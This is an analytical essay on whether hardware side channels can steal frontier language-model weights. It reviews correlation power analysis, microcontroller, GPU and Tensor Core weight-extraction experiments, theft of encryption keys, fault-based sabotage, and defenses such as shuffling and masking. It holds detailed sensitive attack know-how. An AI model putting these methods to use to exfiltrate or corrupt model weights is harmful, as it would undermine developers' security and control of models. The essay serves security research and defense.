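# Whether hardware side channels are a realistic route to stealing frontier model weights

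## Model weights, accelerators and the ways hardware leaks

Hardware side-channel attacks extract secrets from a computer by measuring its physical behavior, without breaking its software. The power a chip draws, the radio waves it emits and the time it takes over a task all vary slightly with the numbers it is processing, and someone who records those variations carefully enough can sometimes work out the numbers. Cryptographers have studied how to extract secret keys this way since the 1990s. More recently, researchers have used the same approach on small neural networks to recover their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Whether anyone could do this to a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, is a much harder question that depends on how such a model runs and what information its chips leak.

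### Weights and what a thief gains from them

A language model is a neural network that converts text into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers it learned in training, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce the next piece of text. The learned numbers are called weights, or parameters. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer.

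Stealing a model's weights is very cheap compared with training the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the developers also needed data and research. A thief with a copy of the weights skips all of this. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the architecture, which is the structure of the network before training, and the computing power to run the model. RAND puts the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. For comparison, Mistral (2026), a French developer, charges customers $2.10 per million output tokens for its largest model, or about a fifth of a cent per thousand.

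The thief can also run the copy without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can recall it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A copy also makes the original easier to attack. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, points out on the blog Computer Architecture Today that full knowledge of a model makes it easier to craft inputs that fool it and to infer details of its training data.

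### A trillion weights on several chips

Developers of closed models generally do not publish their models' parameter counts, but the open model Mistral Large 4 is a reasonable stand-in. Mistral lists it at 1.05 trillion parameters, and Stanciuc (2026) reported the release of its weights in October 2026 in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Some closed models may well be larger.

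At 4 bits per weight, a common compressed format, 1.05 trillion weights take up 4.2 trillion bits, or 525 gigabytes. Real files are somewhat larger: Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, gives about 610 gigabytes for the 4-bit version, presumably because the file also holds scaling factors and keeps some layers at higher precision. At 16 bits per weight, the total would be 2.1 terabytes. The benchmark for any attack is 4.2 trillion bits, since a thief would have to recover roughly that many correctly to get an exact copy of the compressed model.

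A model of this size needs several accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Lautier reports that the compressed version needs four of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, and all the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

Operators commonly divide the work among chips in two ways. In tensor parallelism, they cut each large weight matrix into slices and give each chip one slice to multiply, and the chips then exchange partial results. The launch command Mistral published for Mistral Large 3, the model's predecessor, specifies an eight-way split of this kind. Operators can also place different experts, which are subnetworks of the model, on different chips. Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts and uses only four of them for each token, plus one that always runs,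 so each token uses about 52 billion weights, roughly a twentieth of the total. With either method, a probe over a single chip picks up only part of the model's arithmetic.

The chips also serve many people at once. Fetching weights from memory is slow compared with multiplying by them, so the operator collects tokens from many requests into a batch, fetches each weight once, and multiplies it by the numbers from every request in the batch. Mistral's documentation for Large 3 includes a batch-size setting; raising it increases total output per second but makes each user wait longer. An attacker who sends a prompt therefore controls one row of numbers among many, and the chip's power draw at any moment reflects all of them.

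### Why a chip's signal depends on its data

A digital chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage. Changing a bit means moving electric charge, which takes energy. If a register, a small storage slot inside the processor, holds 00000000, writing 11111111 into it flips eight bits and draws slightly more current than writing 00000001, which flips only one. The current also produces a changing electromagnetic field around the wires, so an antenna can pick up the same difference that a power meter would.

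Engineers use two simple models to predict the size of this effect. One uses the Hamming weight of a number, which is how many of its bits are 1. The other uses the Hamming distance between two numbers, which is how many bits change when one overwrites the other. Both models ignore differences in wire length and transistor size, but attackers have used both to extract model weights.

A side channel is an unintended physical or timing signal that depends on the data a device is processing. A trace is one recording of that signal during one run of the computation. A single trace is usually almost useless, because the signal from one small multiplication is hard to distinguish from everything else the chip is doing. The attacker therefore needs a statistical method that combines many traces.

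### Correlation analysis on one secret weight

The standard method is correlation analysis. The attacker makes many guesses at the secret value, predicts the signal each would cause, and keeps the guess whose predictions best match many measured traces. Cryptographers developed this method to recover encryption keys. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes how it carries over to neural networks, where the model's input is the known value and the weight takes the place of the key.

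Take one multiplication. The attacker knows the input and wants the weight, which has 8 bits and so can take only 256 values. Suppose the true weight is 11 and the chip writes each product into an empty register, so that the power draw rises with the number of 1s in the product. The attacker feeds in 3, 5 and 7 and records a trace each time. He then works out what he should have seen under each guess. Two of the 256 guesses look like this:

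| Known input | Product if the weight is 11 | Number of 1s | Product if the weight is 13 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 (100001) | 2 | 39 (100111) | 4 |
| 5 | 55 (110111) | 5 | 65 (1000001) | 2 |
| 7 | 77 (1001101) | 4 | 91 (1011011) | 5 |

The recorded signal is weakest for input 3, strongest for input 5, and in between for input 7. Of the guesses 11 and 13, only 11 predicts this pattern. The attacker scores each guess by computing Pearson's correlation coefficient between its predictions and the measurements, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for no relation. Without noise, 11 would score 1 here and 13 would score −0.5.

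Three readings aren't enough to identify the weight. The wrong guesses 22, 44 and 88 give the same counts as the correct value, 11, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits to the left and leaves the number of 1s unchanged. More inputs would not separate these guesses, but a better prediction does. In practice the chip adds each product to a running total, and the attacker predicts how many bits change between the old total and the new one, which depends on where the digits sit.

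Noise is the larger problem. On a real chip, the right guess may correlate only very weakly with the measurements, and the number of traces needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so a correlation ten times weaker requires about a hundred times as many traces. A GPU makes this worse by doing a great deal of work in parallel, most of which is noise to the attacker. Horvath and colleagues partly compensate for this by using the fact that the chip multiplies the same weight by many different inputs. An attacker who knows those inputs can predict their combined effect.

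The method reduces the number of guesses by recovering weights one at a time. Recovering two 8-bit weights separately takes 512 guesses, while guessing both together would take 65,536. But this works only if the attacker can observe something that depends on just one unknown weight. Accelerators often add several products together before they write the result anywhere an attacker can observe it. If a sum includes four unknown 8-bit weights, there are about 4.3 billion possible combinations.

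The attacker must also know the inputs to each layer he targets. He can work out the inputs to a language model's first layer from the prompt if he already knows how the model turns tokens into numbers. To calculate the inputs to a deeper layer, he needs the weights of the layers before it, so errors in those weights would carry forward.

### Listening, sharing a machine and causing faults

People often discuss four quite different activities under the heading of hardware attacks, and they demand very different things of the attacker.

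Near-field measurement uses a probe held at the chip, where the signal is strongest and the attacker can target the part that does the arithmetic. This requires physical access to the hardware, and on many machines the attacker would first have to remove the heatsink, which could make the chip overheat and shut down.

Far-field measurement uses an antenna at a distance. Physicists place the start of the far field at R = 2D²/λ, where D is the largest dimension of the radiating part and λ is the wavelength. Horvath and colleagues apply this formula to a consumer GPU with a die 2.5 centimetres across, running at about 2.6 gigahertz. The wavelength is about 12 centimetres, so the far field begins only about 1 centimetre from the die. They caution that the die may not be the part that radiates, in which case the boundary would lie elsewhere. A far-field attacker doesn't have to open anything,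 but the signal is much weaker, and metal shielding would block it.

A co-located attacker runs code on the same machine or chip as the victim, for instance by renting space on a shared cloud server, and measures how the victim's work affects his own. He needs no physical access to the hardware. If the victim's work has just pushed the attacker's data out of a shared cache, a small fast memory, the attacker's next read takes longer, and the delay gives him information about what the victim did. Rakin's post on Computer Architecture Today lists cache timing, memory access patterns and the switching of a GPU between programs as such channels. They tend to reveal which operations the victim ran and in what order, but the values of individual weights are much harder to recover this way.

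Unlike the other attacks, which only observe the hardware, a fault attack makes it compute or store something wrong, for example by dropping the supply voltage at the right moment or firing a laser at the chip. Causing a fault doesn't copy anything by itself, but it can damage a model or weaken another protection.

Rowhammer is a fault attack on main memory, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in tightly packed rows of cells. A program that repeatedly accesses one row can disturb the charge in neighboring rows enough to flip some of their bits. Those rows can hold someone else's data, so an attacker running code on the same machine can alter a victim's memory without permission to write to it.

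### Architecture, exact weights and imitations

A claim that someone "stole a model" through a side channel can mean at least three things, and the differences between them are enormous.

The architecture is the least valuable target, because someone who has only the architecture still has to pay to train the model. For Mistral Large 4, it consists of facts such as the number and size of the layers and the use of 128 experts, which would fit in a short document. RAND considers a model's architecture harder to guard than its weights, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it.

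A thief who obtains the exact weights, all 4.2 trillion bits, has the original model with all its capabilities. RAND notes that the thief might also be able to infer the architecture from the weights' structure.

An imitation is a different model that behaves like the original on the inputs the thief cares about. The thief can make one without access to the hardware by sending the original many questions and training his own model on the answers. The developer can make this harder by limiting the number of queries or making the outputs less precise. Side channels could help the imitator a little. Rakin suggests that coarse facts, such as how many weights are zero or how many bits each one takes up, would give the training a head start. He thinks this is a more realistic aim for large models than recovering every weight.

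Many companies adapt open models with a technique called LoRA, which changes only a small subset of the weights. Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief can download the open model and needs to extract only the changes. If a developer trains a model from scratch and keeps all of it private, the thief has to recover every weight to make an exact copy.

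## Four views of the threat

Many people who study the problem think a side channel could never deliver the trillions of correct bits needed for an exact copy of a frontier model. Some of them point out that it could still deliver a short secret key that unlocks the encrypted weights. Others want developers to prepare for direct theft anyway, because states may have unpublished methods. One can also argue that hardware attacks threaten a model's integrity (whether it still computes what its developer trained it to compute) more than its secrecy. This fourth view is an inference from recent work on sabotage and has no well-known advocate.

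### Reading the weights out directly

The best-known statement of the skeptical view is in a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, who interviewed 32 experts, mostly from government, the security industry and AI companies. Nevo and colleagues write that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, because the weights are so large and side channels are so slow, but they offer no calculation. The experts' opinions varied especially widely on two kinds of attack, one of which was side channels. The experts also agreed much less about what the most capable states can do than about what ordinary criminals can do.

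The speed of a leak has a mathematical limit. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the standard formula:

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

Here C is the most bits per second that a channel can carry, B is the width of the frequency band, and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. Suppose an eavesdropper has a band one megahertz wide and the signal is a thousandth as strong as the noise. The limit is then about 1,440 bits per second, and 4.2 trillion bits would take about 92 years. If the signal were as strong as the noise, the limit would be a million bits per second and it would take 49 days.

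These numbers are only illustrative. A real attack on one such channel would fall well short of the limit, because accidental leakage isn't encoded to make the weights easy to recover. But an attacker might use a wider band or several probes. So the size of the model doesn't by itself determine whether an attack is realistic, and much depends on how clean a signal the attacker can get.

Rakin, who has written a prize-winning paper on recovering weights, makes a stronger claim. Giving his personal views on Computer Architecture Today, he calls exact recovery "practically impossible" for large networks. He argues that researchers with physical probes have recovered the weights of simple networks on small devices, and researchers running code on shared machines have recovered architectures, but no existing side channel scales predictably to recovering billions of weights. He suspects that complete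 recovery may be too ambitious even for a fairly small vision model. Attackers usually fill in the missing weights by training, but this requires some of the victim's training data, which the victim normally keeps private.

Even people who build the attacks accept much of this. Horvath and colleagues, who extracted weights from the specialised matrix units of a small GPU, write that extracting every layer of a model remains challenging, mainly because of the computation needed to work out each weight. That obstacle is separate from the speed of the leak. They also say their far-field attack is not yet practical.

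These points make a strong case that no one could copy a frontier model with published methods, but a weaker case against side channels in general, because a thief may not need to extract the whole model through one.

### Taking a key instead

RAND reports the doubt about direct theft but warns in the same passage that side channels can still undermine the security of the weights. An attacker could extract a key that decrypts the weights, or a credential that makes a server release them.

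An exact copy of a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight contains about 16 billion times as much information as a common 256-bit encryption key. A side channel that is far too slow to copy the model could therefore still be fast enough to steal the key that encrypts it.

In an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo describes how electricity use can reveal an encryption key. RSA, a widely used encryption method, raises a number to a secret exponent. A simple program works through the exponent one bit at a time, squaring the running result at every bit and also multiplying if the bit is 1. Squaring and multiplying draw different amounts of electricity, so someone watching the power supply can tell them apart. For example, the sequence square, multiply, square, square, multiply, square, multiply reveals the bits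 1011. Nevo says an attacker could break the encryption within minutes this way, though he calls the trick old. Careful programmers now avoid giving the two kinds of bit such different patterns.

RAND adds several cases. Researchers have extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000, and others found that an optimization in Apple's processors leaked secret keys. Credentials can also leak far from the data center. In 2023, Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad showed that a phone's microphone can pick up enough of the sound of typing to identify a password with high probability, at least in some circumstances. An attacker with malware on an employee's phone could use this to steal passwords typed on a computer on the same desk.

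None of these thefts yields a model by itself. Someone with a decryption key still needs the encrypted file, and someone with a password still needs to reach the server and copy out hundreds of gigabytes without the developer noticing. Those other steps are ordinary hacking or burglary. I think that makes the view more credible, since the side channel only has to leak a key or password, which is far less data than the weights.

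### Planning for direct theft

RAND reports doubt about direct theft but also gives reasons to suspect that current assessments underestimate attackers. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, so judging by detected attacks will underestimate the advanced ones. Cost estimates can also lead to underestimates, because a state can cheaply reuse a tool it has already built. RAND also considers AI accelerators more vulnerable because the technology is young, and it expects attacks on models to become more specialised, as attacks on RSA keys did.

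TEMPEST is the usual name for eavesdropping on a machine's unintended emissions, especially electromagnetic ones, and for the standards that protect against it. Several governments knew of such attacks around the Second World War, but the first unclassified paper on them, by Wim van Eck, did not appear until 1985. Nevo concludes that states could collect information this way for about four decades while almost nobody else knew to guard against it. They put recording devices in neighbouring rooms and pointed lasers at windows. In one of RAND's examples, an intelligence service picked up the sounds of an Egyptian cipher machine with microphones in an office below the embassy. By 1988 a US Navy manual was warning that foreign governments continually attacked American communications through such emissions.

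Nevo's second precedent is differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers by tracking how differences between inputs affect the outputs. It became public in the late 1980s and defeated most of the ciphers that existed before it. IBM later disclosed that it had found the technique in the mid-1970s, and that the US National Security Agency already knew of it then. Nevo argues that if intelligence agencies were that far ahead twice, defenders should expect them to have whole classes of attack that outsiders have not thought of.

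Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, apply this reasoning to model weights in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They judge it plausible that some hostile states could extract weights directly "under certain conditions". They acknowledge the argument that emanations carry too little information to reveal more than keys and other helpful details, but say their investigation suggests the technology may be far more advanced than people realise.

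The public cannot check this judgement because the Harrises blacked out the passage that leads up to it. They describe only one supporting demonstration, in which someone showed them how to reconstruct a small model's architecture from the power consumption of its hardware. Published research already covers that much, and it falls far short of recovering a trillion weights.

The general argument from secrecy has the same weakness, because a lack of evidence fits both a well-kept secret and a capability that doesn't exist. The precedents are also a selected group, since people retell the cases in which an agency turned out to be decades ahead and not the cases in which it wasn't. And a cipher machine's secrets are tiny compared with a frontier model's weights, so extracting them doesn't show that anyone has overcome the limit on throughput. Nevo himself rejects the idea that nothing can stop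 the strongest states, since they are known to have wanted some information and failed to get it. He also rejects the idea that standard industry practice is enough, and describes the uncertainty in between as huge.

MIRI proposes reducing the capacity of every physical channel out of the building, which might spare a defender from having to guess what an adversary knows. The proposal assumes that the number of independent channels is finite and that a defender can cover them all. Its author admits that this is a strong claim and asks for criticism. If the claim holds, a secret technique for interpreting signals would be of little use, because the adversary would receive almost no signal.

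The best argument for planning ahead is that, according to the Harrises, developers must include many defenses in a data center's design because they cannot bring an existing one up to the proper standard afterwards. The defenses they list are shielding, distance between sensitive equipment and ventilation ducts, fibre-optic cables in place of copper, and controlled zones around the building. Current standards give developers little push to plan for these. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified settings. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* proposes modeling the most sensitive data centers on the thick-walled rooms where American officials handle secret material. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center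 Security* proposes that governments fund research on hardening the chips themselves. A developer could reasonably pay for some of these measures without believing that direct theft is likely.

A thief may also settle for part of a model. That would be enough for the adapted open models that Horvath and colleagues have in mind, but not obviously for a frontier model whose developer has released no weights. RAND leaves open whether part of such a model's weights would be useful. It raises the question when discussing theft through repeated queries, where it matters just as much.

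### Corrupting the model

Sabotaging a model may require an attacker to change only a few bits, if they can find ones that matter, while stealing it requires extracting trillions. Rowhammer and other fault attacks can change bits without reading them. Low throughput therefore does much less to protect a model against tampering than against theft. A saboteur also has no large file to move past the developer's network monitoring.

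In a talk that FAR.AI published as *Security*, Lisa Thiergart says that people have recently been discussing sabotage more, both of training data and of the model itself and its integrity. She means sabotage in general, and doesn't claim that hardware faults are the most likely means or that they matter more than theft. The Harrises also expect sabotage, but much of what they describe would shut down a data center. In one of their examples, an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 disables a $2 billion facility for more than six months. Such an attack seriously threatens the model's availability but doesn't alter its weights.

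There are good replies to the argument. A saboteur has to reach the right memory, and many random changes might have no noticeable effect. A developer who discovers the damage can also reload a clean copy, but can never recall a stolen one. Reloading only works if the saved copy is clean, however, and the Foundation for American Innovation considers existing standards inadequate on the integrity of checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from which a developer recovers, and on access to them. Corruption may well be easier than theft, but it isn't necessarily more harmful.

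RAND's 2024 report leaves integrity out of scope, so it cannot settle the comparison. It does mention one way corruption could lead to theft. If a developer uses a model to screen network traffic or catch malicious prompts, an attacker who causes that model to make mistakes could weaken the defences around the weights.

### Where the views conflict

Most of these positions are compatible. RAND reports the doubt about direct theft and warns about keys in consecutive sentences, and the Harrises repeat both points before adding their own. A planner can also guard against both theft and corruption. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for facilities that protect the confidentiality and integrity of weights against the most advanced states. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the report recommends such facilities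 for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

The sharpest conflict is between Rakin, who calls exact recovery practically impossible, and the Harrises, who find direct theft plausible. Even they are partly addressing different questions, since Rakin is judging existing side channels as a researcher and the Harrises are guessing at what states keep secret.

The most basic question is what anyone has recovered from a real chip, and whether that chip resembled the ones that run frontier models. Another is whether the attacks scale. An attack that works on a few hundred weights might work on a trillion with enough time and money, or it might fail altogether when the model is split across many chips that each serve many users.

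Access matters just as much, since someone who can open a server in a guarded data center to place a probe may have easier things to steal. The warning about keys depends on whether the right key ever passes through hardware that leaks, and on what else a thief needs besides the key.

Finally, an attacker will compare side channels with other ways to steal weights. When Rodriguez asked Nevo which attack worried him most, Nevo found it hard to choose, but he named software vulnerabilities first, then human insiders. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports the Harrises' view that neither existing data centers nor the AI labs are secure enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing weights. If they are right, a state that wants a frontier model may have little reason to use side channels.

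## What attacks on real chips have recovered

Researchers have extracted weights from microcontrollers (the small computers inside appliances and wearables), FPGAs (chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure) and the graphics processors (GPUs) on small NVIDIA boards. On a microcontroller, one team recovered a whole network of about 279,000 weights. The GPU attacks recovered weights from only the first layer or two of image classifiers. A 2026 experiment on a language model targeted three weights and identified one.

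### Whole networks on microcontrollers

In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) attacked two common microcontrollers, an 8-bit Atmel ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3 running at 84 megahertz. They assumed an attacker who has the device and can feed it random inputs and see its outputs, but doesn't know how many layers the network has and has none of its training data. The researchers recorded the electromagnetic signal with a near-field probe and an oscilloscope, after opening the chip package to get a cleaner reading. They think a better antenna would make opening the package unnecessary, but they didn't test this.

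These chips do one multiplication at a time, so the attacker can pick out individual operations in a trace. Each neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs, appears as a run of multiplications followed by an activation function, which turns the sum into the neuron's output. The attacker can count the neurons by eye and identify the activation function by how long it takes. On the 8-bit chip, the ReLU function took about 6 microseconds and softmax took about 814.

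The attacker then finds the weights by correlation analysis. Each weight was a 32-bit number, which allows about 4.3 billion values, so Batina and colleagues narrowed the search by first trying only values between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. They used 1,000 traces in each test on the 8-bit chip. The ARM chip gave a noisier signal, so they needed twice as many measurements, which added roughly 20 seconds.

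To find where one layer ends and the next begins, the attacker analyses the next neuron twice, first assuming that it receives the same inputs as the neurons he has just recovered, then assuming that it receives their outputs. The correct assumption gives the higher correlation. Once he has recovered every weight in a layer, he moves on to the next, whose inputs he can now calculate. He can use the same traces to recover many weights.

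The recovered weights are approximate. In one test, the attack returned 0.890625 for a true weight of 0.89. Weights are easier to steal than encryption keys in this respect, because a key with one wrong digit is useless, while a network whose weights are all very slightly off works almost as well as the original.

Batina and colleagues tried the full method on three networks on the ARM chip. The smallest, which analysts use to evaluate the security of other chips, has about 6,050 weights by its published dimensions. The original was 60.9% accurate and the copy was 60.87% accurate. For a classifier of handwritten digits with about 278,800 weights, the original's accuracy was 98.16% and the copy's was 98.15%. The third was a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights called kernels across an image. It stored its values in 8 bits, and accuracy was 78.47% for the original and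 78.11% for the copy. The attack on this network needed between 10,000 and 50,000 traces, depending on which intermediate result the attacker targeted.

The attack works for small networks on simple chips, but the conditions strongly favored the attacker. The chip did almost nothing except the calculation he wanted to observe, and the software had no protection against side channels.

### BarraCUDA and the first weights from a GPU

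On a GPU, many threads (parallel strands of a program) add noise to the signal. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovered weights despite this noise from two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers with a built-in GPU. Four of the five researchers later worked on Kraken.

In their first version, from 2023, the attack recovered only ten weights and the two constants that the layers add to their sums. The network had two layers, each with one five-weight kernel. The attack took 15 million traces, which the team collected and processed over ten days. They reported the vulnerability to NVIDIA, which classified it as low severity and recommended that users prevent physical access to their systems.

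The final version uses EfficientNet-B0, a real image classifier with millions of weights, but sets those weights to random numbers instead of trained values. The experiment therefore measures how many values an attacker can read and doesn't produce a working copy of a trained model.

The attacker in BarraCUDA knows the network's architecture and inputs, and owns a second board of the same type to practise on. He first disassembles NVIDIA's compiled software to learn the order in which the chip adds up its products. On the practice board, he records one set of traces with a particular weight held constant and another with that weight changing at random. The signal depends on that weight at the moments when the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. He then takes traces from the target board and runs the correlation analysis only at those moments.

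Horváth and colleagues removed the heatsinks from both boards and cooled the chips with an external fan. They got good results with the probe placed between capacitors in the power circuit beside the chip, so an attacker doesn't need to find one exact spot on the silicon. Their oscilloscope took 10 billion samples per second, and they saw no leakage at less than half that rate.

The reported attack on the Jetson Nano, with 16-bit weights, recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers using up to 20 million traces. Collecting 20 million traces would take about 13 days at the pace of the 2023 experiment. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, with 8-bit weights, the attack reportedly recovered 316 parameters from the first layer. Recovering a weight on this chip took about 300,000 traces on average, and up to 3 million for the hardest.

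Horváth and colleagues stopped after one layer on the Orin Nano because there were too many guesses to test. From the second layer onward, each result the chip writes out depends on four unknown weights, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. An attacker can avoid testing them all by choosing inputs that make three of the four products zero. They did this successfully on a separate network with a single layer of 512 neurons, where one set of traces was enough for all the neurons. But the attacker controls only the first layer's inputs. Horváth and colleagues suggest working backward to find inputs that produce zeros deeper in the network, though they leave open whether this would work in practice.

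Even the larger extraction recovered less than 1% of EfficientNet-B0. Horváth and colleagues say that extracting the full model would take more computing power than they had, but that a well-funded company or state could get enough.

On the Orin Nano, 500,000 traces were still enough to recover a weight when the GPU processed 16 inputs at a time instead of one. The larger batch created 14 times as many threads, but a small GPU can run only so many at once, so the batch mainly made the calculation take longer. A larger GPU would run more of those threads at once, so the result may not apply to larger GPUs.

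### Kraken at close range

BarraCUDA targeted the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units. Language models rely mostly on Tensor Cores, separate units that multiply whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues extracted weights from calculations on Tensor Cores, which they say nobody had done before.

Their target was again a Jetson Orin Nano, this time running a small two-layer convolutional network. The chip's silicon has no metal cover and is transparent to infrared light, so they photographed the chip's internal structure in infrared to locate the blocks that do the arithmetic. They placed the probe over or near one of these blocks and took 20 billion readings per second. They recovered all 288 of the first layer's 8-bit weights.

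Much of the improvement comes from a better prediction of the signal. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 called warps. BarraCUDA's predictions covered a single thread and treated the rest as noise. Kraken's predictions cover all 16 inputs that one instruction multiplies by the same weight:

P = HD(a₁, b₁) + HD(a₂, b₂) + … + HD(a₁₆, b₁₆)

Here aᵢ is the running total for input i before the instruction, bᵢ is the total after it, and HD is the Hamming distance between them.

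With this method, Horvath and colleagues report needing averages of 100,000 to 300,000 traces per weight, compared with the millions that BarraCUDA required. This comparison slightly overstates Kraken's improvement, because BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights on the same type of board was about 300,000. But Kraken's target was harder to attack, since it ran at a higher clock speed and used Tensor Cores, whose greater parallelism adds noise.

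A second improvement combines several leaks of the same weight within one trace. These occur because the network applies each kernel to many parts of the image in turn. Horvath and colleagues added the signal readings from two or three of these moments, squared the sum, and correlated the result with the combined prediction. In their best example, which used three moments, the correct value ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

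The attacker in these experiments chose the inputs. The leaked value depends on four weights, as it did in BarraCUDA's deeper layers, so the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero and recovered one weight at a time. They expect that guessing all four weights together would take more traces. They also suggest zeroing only two inputs at a time and recovering the weights in pairs, which would take 65,536 guesses per pair.

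I think the near-field result is convincing evidence that Tensor Cores don't hide the weights. But it covers only one layer of a tiny network, on a bare chip that the attacker completely controlled.

### Three weights of a language model, from a metre away

The second half of Kraken replaces the probe with an antenna. The target was an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model from Meta with about a billion weights. Horvath and colleagues placed the antenna 25 centimetres from the chip with the computer's glass panel removed, and then 100 centimetres away with glass in between. They did not modify the card.

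They treated the GPU's clock as a radio transmitter. The clock produces a steady wave at 2,565 megahertz, and the chip's activity makes the wave slightly stronger or weaker, much as an AM station varies the strength of its signal to carry sound:

s(t) = A(t) cos(2πft + φ)

The attacker wants A(t), the wave's changing strength. The frequency f and the phase φ (where the wave starts in its cycle) contain no information about the weights. A software-defined radio, a receiver that does its tuning and processing largely in software, can remove the fast wave and record only A(t). The attacker therefore doesn't need an expensive oscilloscope that can sample the full wave.

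Each new token was visible as a separate stretch of the recording, and larger batches took longer. To look for signs of the weights themselves, the researchers compared traces in which one weight stayed fixed with traces in which it changed at random. After 300,000 traces they could detect the difference, even though only one weight in a billion had changed.

However, the whole batch in these tests consisted of copies of the same input, up to 128 of them, so every copy strengthened the same signal. On a public service, other people's prompts would take up most of the batch.

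Working out a weight's value is also much harder than detecting that the weight affects the signal. To recover values, Horvath and colleagues picked one weight from each of three matrices in the model's first layer. The chip adds eight products together before it writes a result to the register they were targeting, so they assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights and wanted only the eighth. They also considered only the limited range in which this layer's weights fall, which left 5,106 possible values. From 100 centimetres away, through glass, they recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 different inputs, 2 million in total, and averaged the traces for each input.

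Out of 5,106 possible values, the correct one ranked first for one of the three weights, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. Rankings this high would be very unlikely if the signal contained no information about the weights. But an attacker who took the top-ranked value each time would have got two of the three weights wrong, even after being told the values of seven neighboring weights. Horvath and colleagues estimate that without those values, each weight would require a search of up to 44 bits.

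Horvath and colleagues concede that the far-field attack isn't practical yet, and they identify another problem that also affects close-range attacks. An attacker can give an image classifier almost any numbers, including convenient zeros, but a language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, so the attacker can choose only among the lists the model already has. The chosen-input method that worked on the Jetson board therefore fails on language models, and the attacker would have to target individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores. The researchers left this for future work because they don't know exactly how the Tensor Cores compute their partial sums. They mention that laser faults could possibly hold part of a calculation constant, but doubt that this would be very practical.

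### Shuffling and masking

The experiments on microcontrollers and GPUs described above all targeted chips with no defenses against side-channel attacks. Batina and colleagues proposed two defenses that cryptographers already use. Shuffling performs the multiplications within a layer in a new random order on every run, so the attacker can no longer assume that the same moment in every trace belongs to the same weight. Masking combines the inputs and weights with fresh random numbers before the calculation and cancels their effect at the end. The chip never handles the true values directly, so its signal no longer correlates with them.

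*BlackJack* (2023) describes a hardware version of shuffling and tests it against a reproduction of the 2019 attack. The attacker's copies lost less than 1% in accuracy without shuffling, but with shuffling, a copy built from the weights recovered from one of the networks was right only 11.7% of the time.

Both defenses need a good source of random numbers, which takes up space on the chip and slows it down, and masking also adds extra calculation. For some networks, Horváth and colleagues suggest a measure with less overhead, in which the chip starts each running total from the layer's secret constant instead of from zero. The attacker would then have to guess the constant and the first weight together, which raises the search from 16 bits to 32 for 16-bit numbers. This doesn't work for the 8-bit networks they tested, because those store the constant in a different format.

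Masking isn't a complete defense either. Cryptographers have long defeated it by combining several leaks from the same trace, and Kraken uses the same technique to reduce the number of measurements rather than to defeat masking. Horvath and colleagues still expect either defense to hinder close-range attacks significantly.

### FPGAs, other accelerators and data-center chips

FPGAs are harder to attack than microcontrollers but easier than GPUs. Like GPUs, they do many operations in parallel, but those in these experiments ran at much lower clock speeds. Horváth and colleagues list six attacks that recovered weights from FPGAs. Three of the targets had binary weights, the simplest kind, and the other three had 8-bit weights. The attacker often had inside knowledge. In one case from 2020, the attacker knew the network's architecture and the details of the hardware design, according to the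 survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021).

A more recent survey in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) also describes NNLeak, which extracted full models from an accelerator by analysing its power use in several stages. However, four of the six attacks in the survey's discussion of FPGAs and custom accelerators recover the user's inputs, such as private images, rather than the weights.

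Some results that sound like model theft recover only the architecture. TPUXtract, an electromagnetic attack on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices outside the data center, recovered the settings of each layer but no weights. Yarom, Weissbart and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Architecture Extraction on Edge GPU*, trained a neural network to tell which of 15 well-known image classifiers a Jetson Nano was running. Maia, Xiao and colleagues recovered architecture from the magnetic field around a graphics card's power cable, which is far easier to reach than the chip. These attacks can work with much cruder signals than weight recovery needs, because the attacker only has to recognise a sequence of operations.

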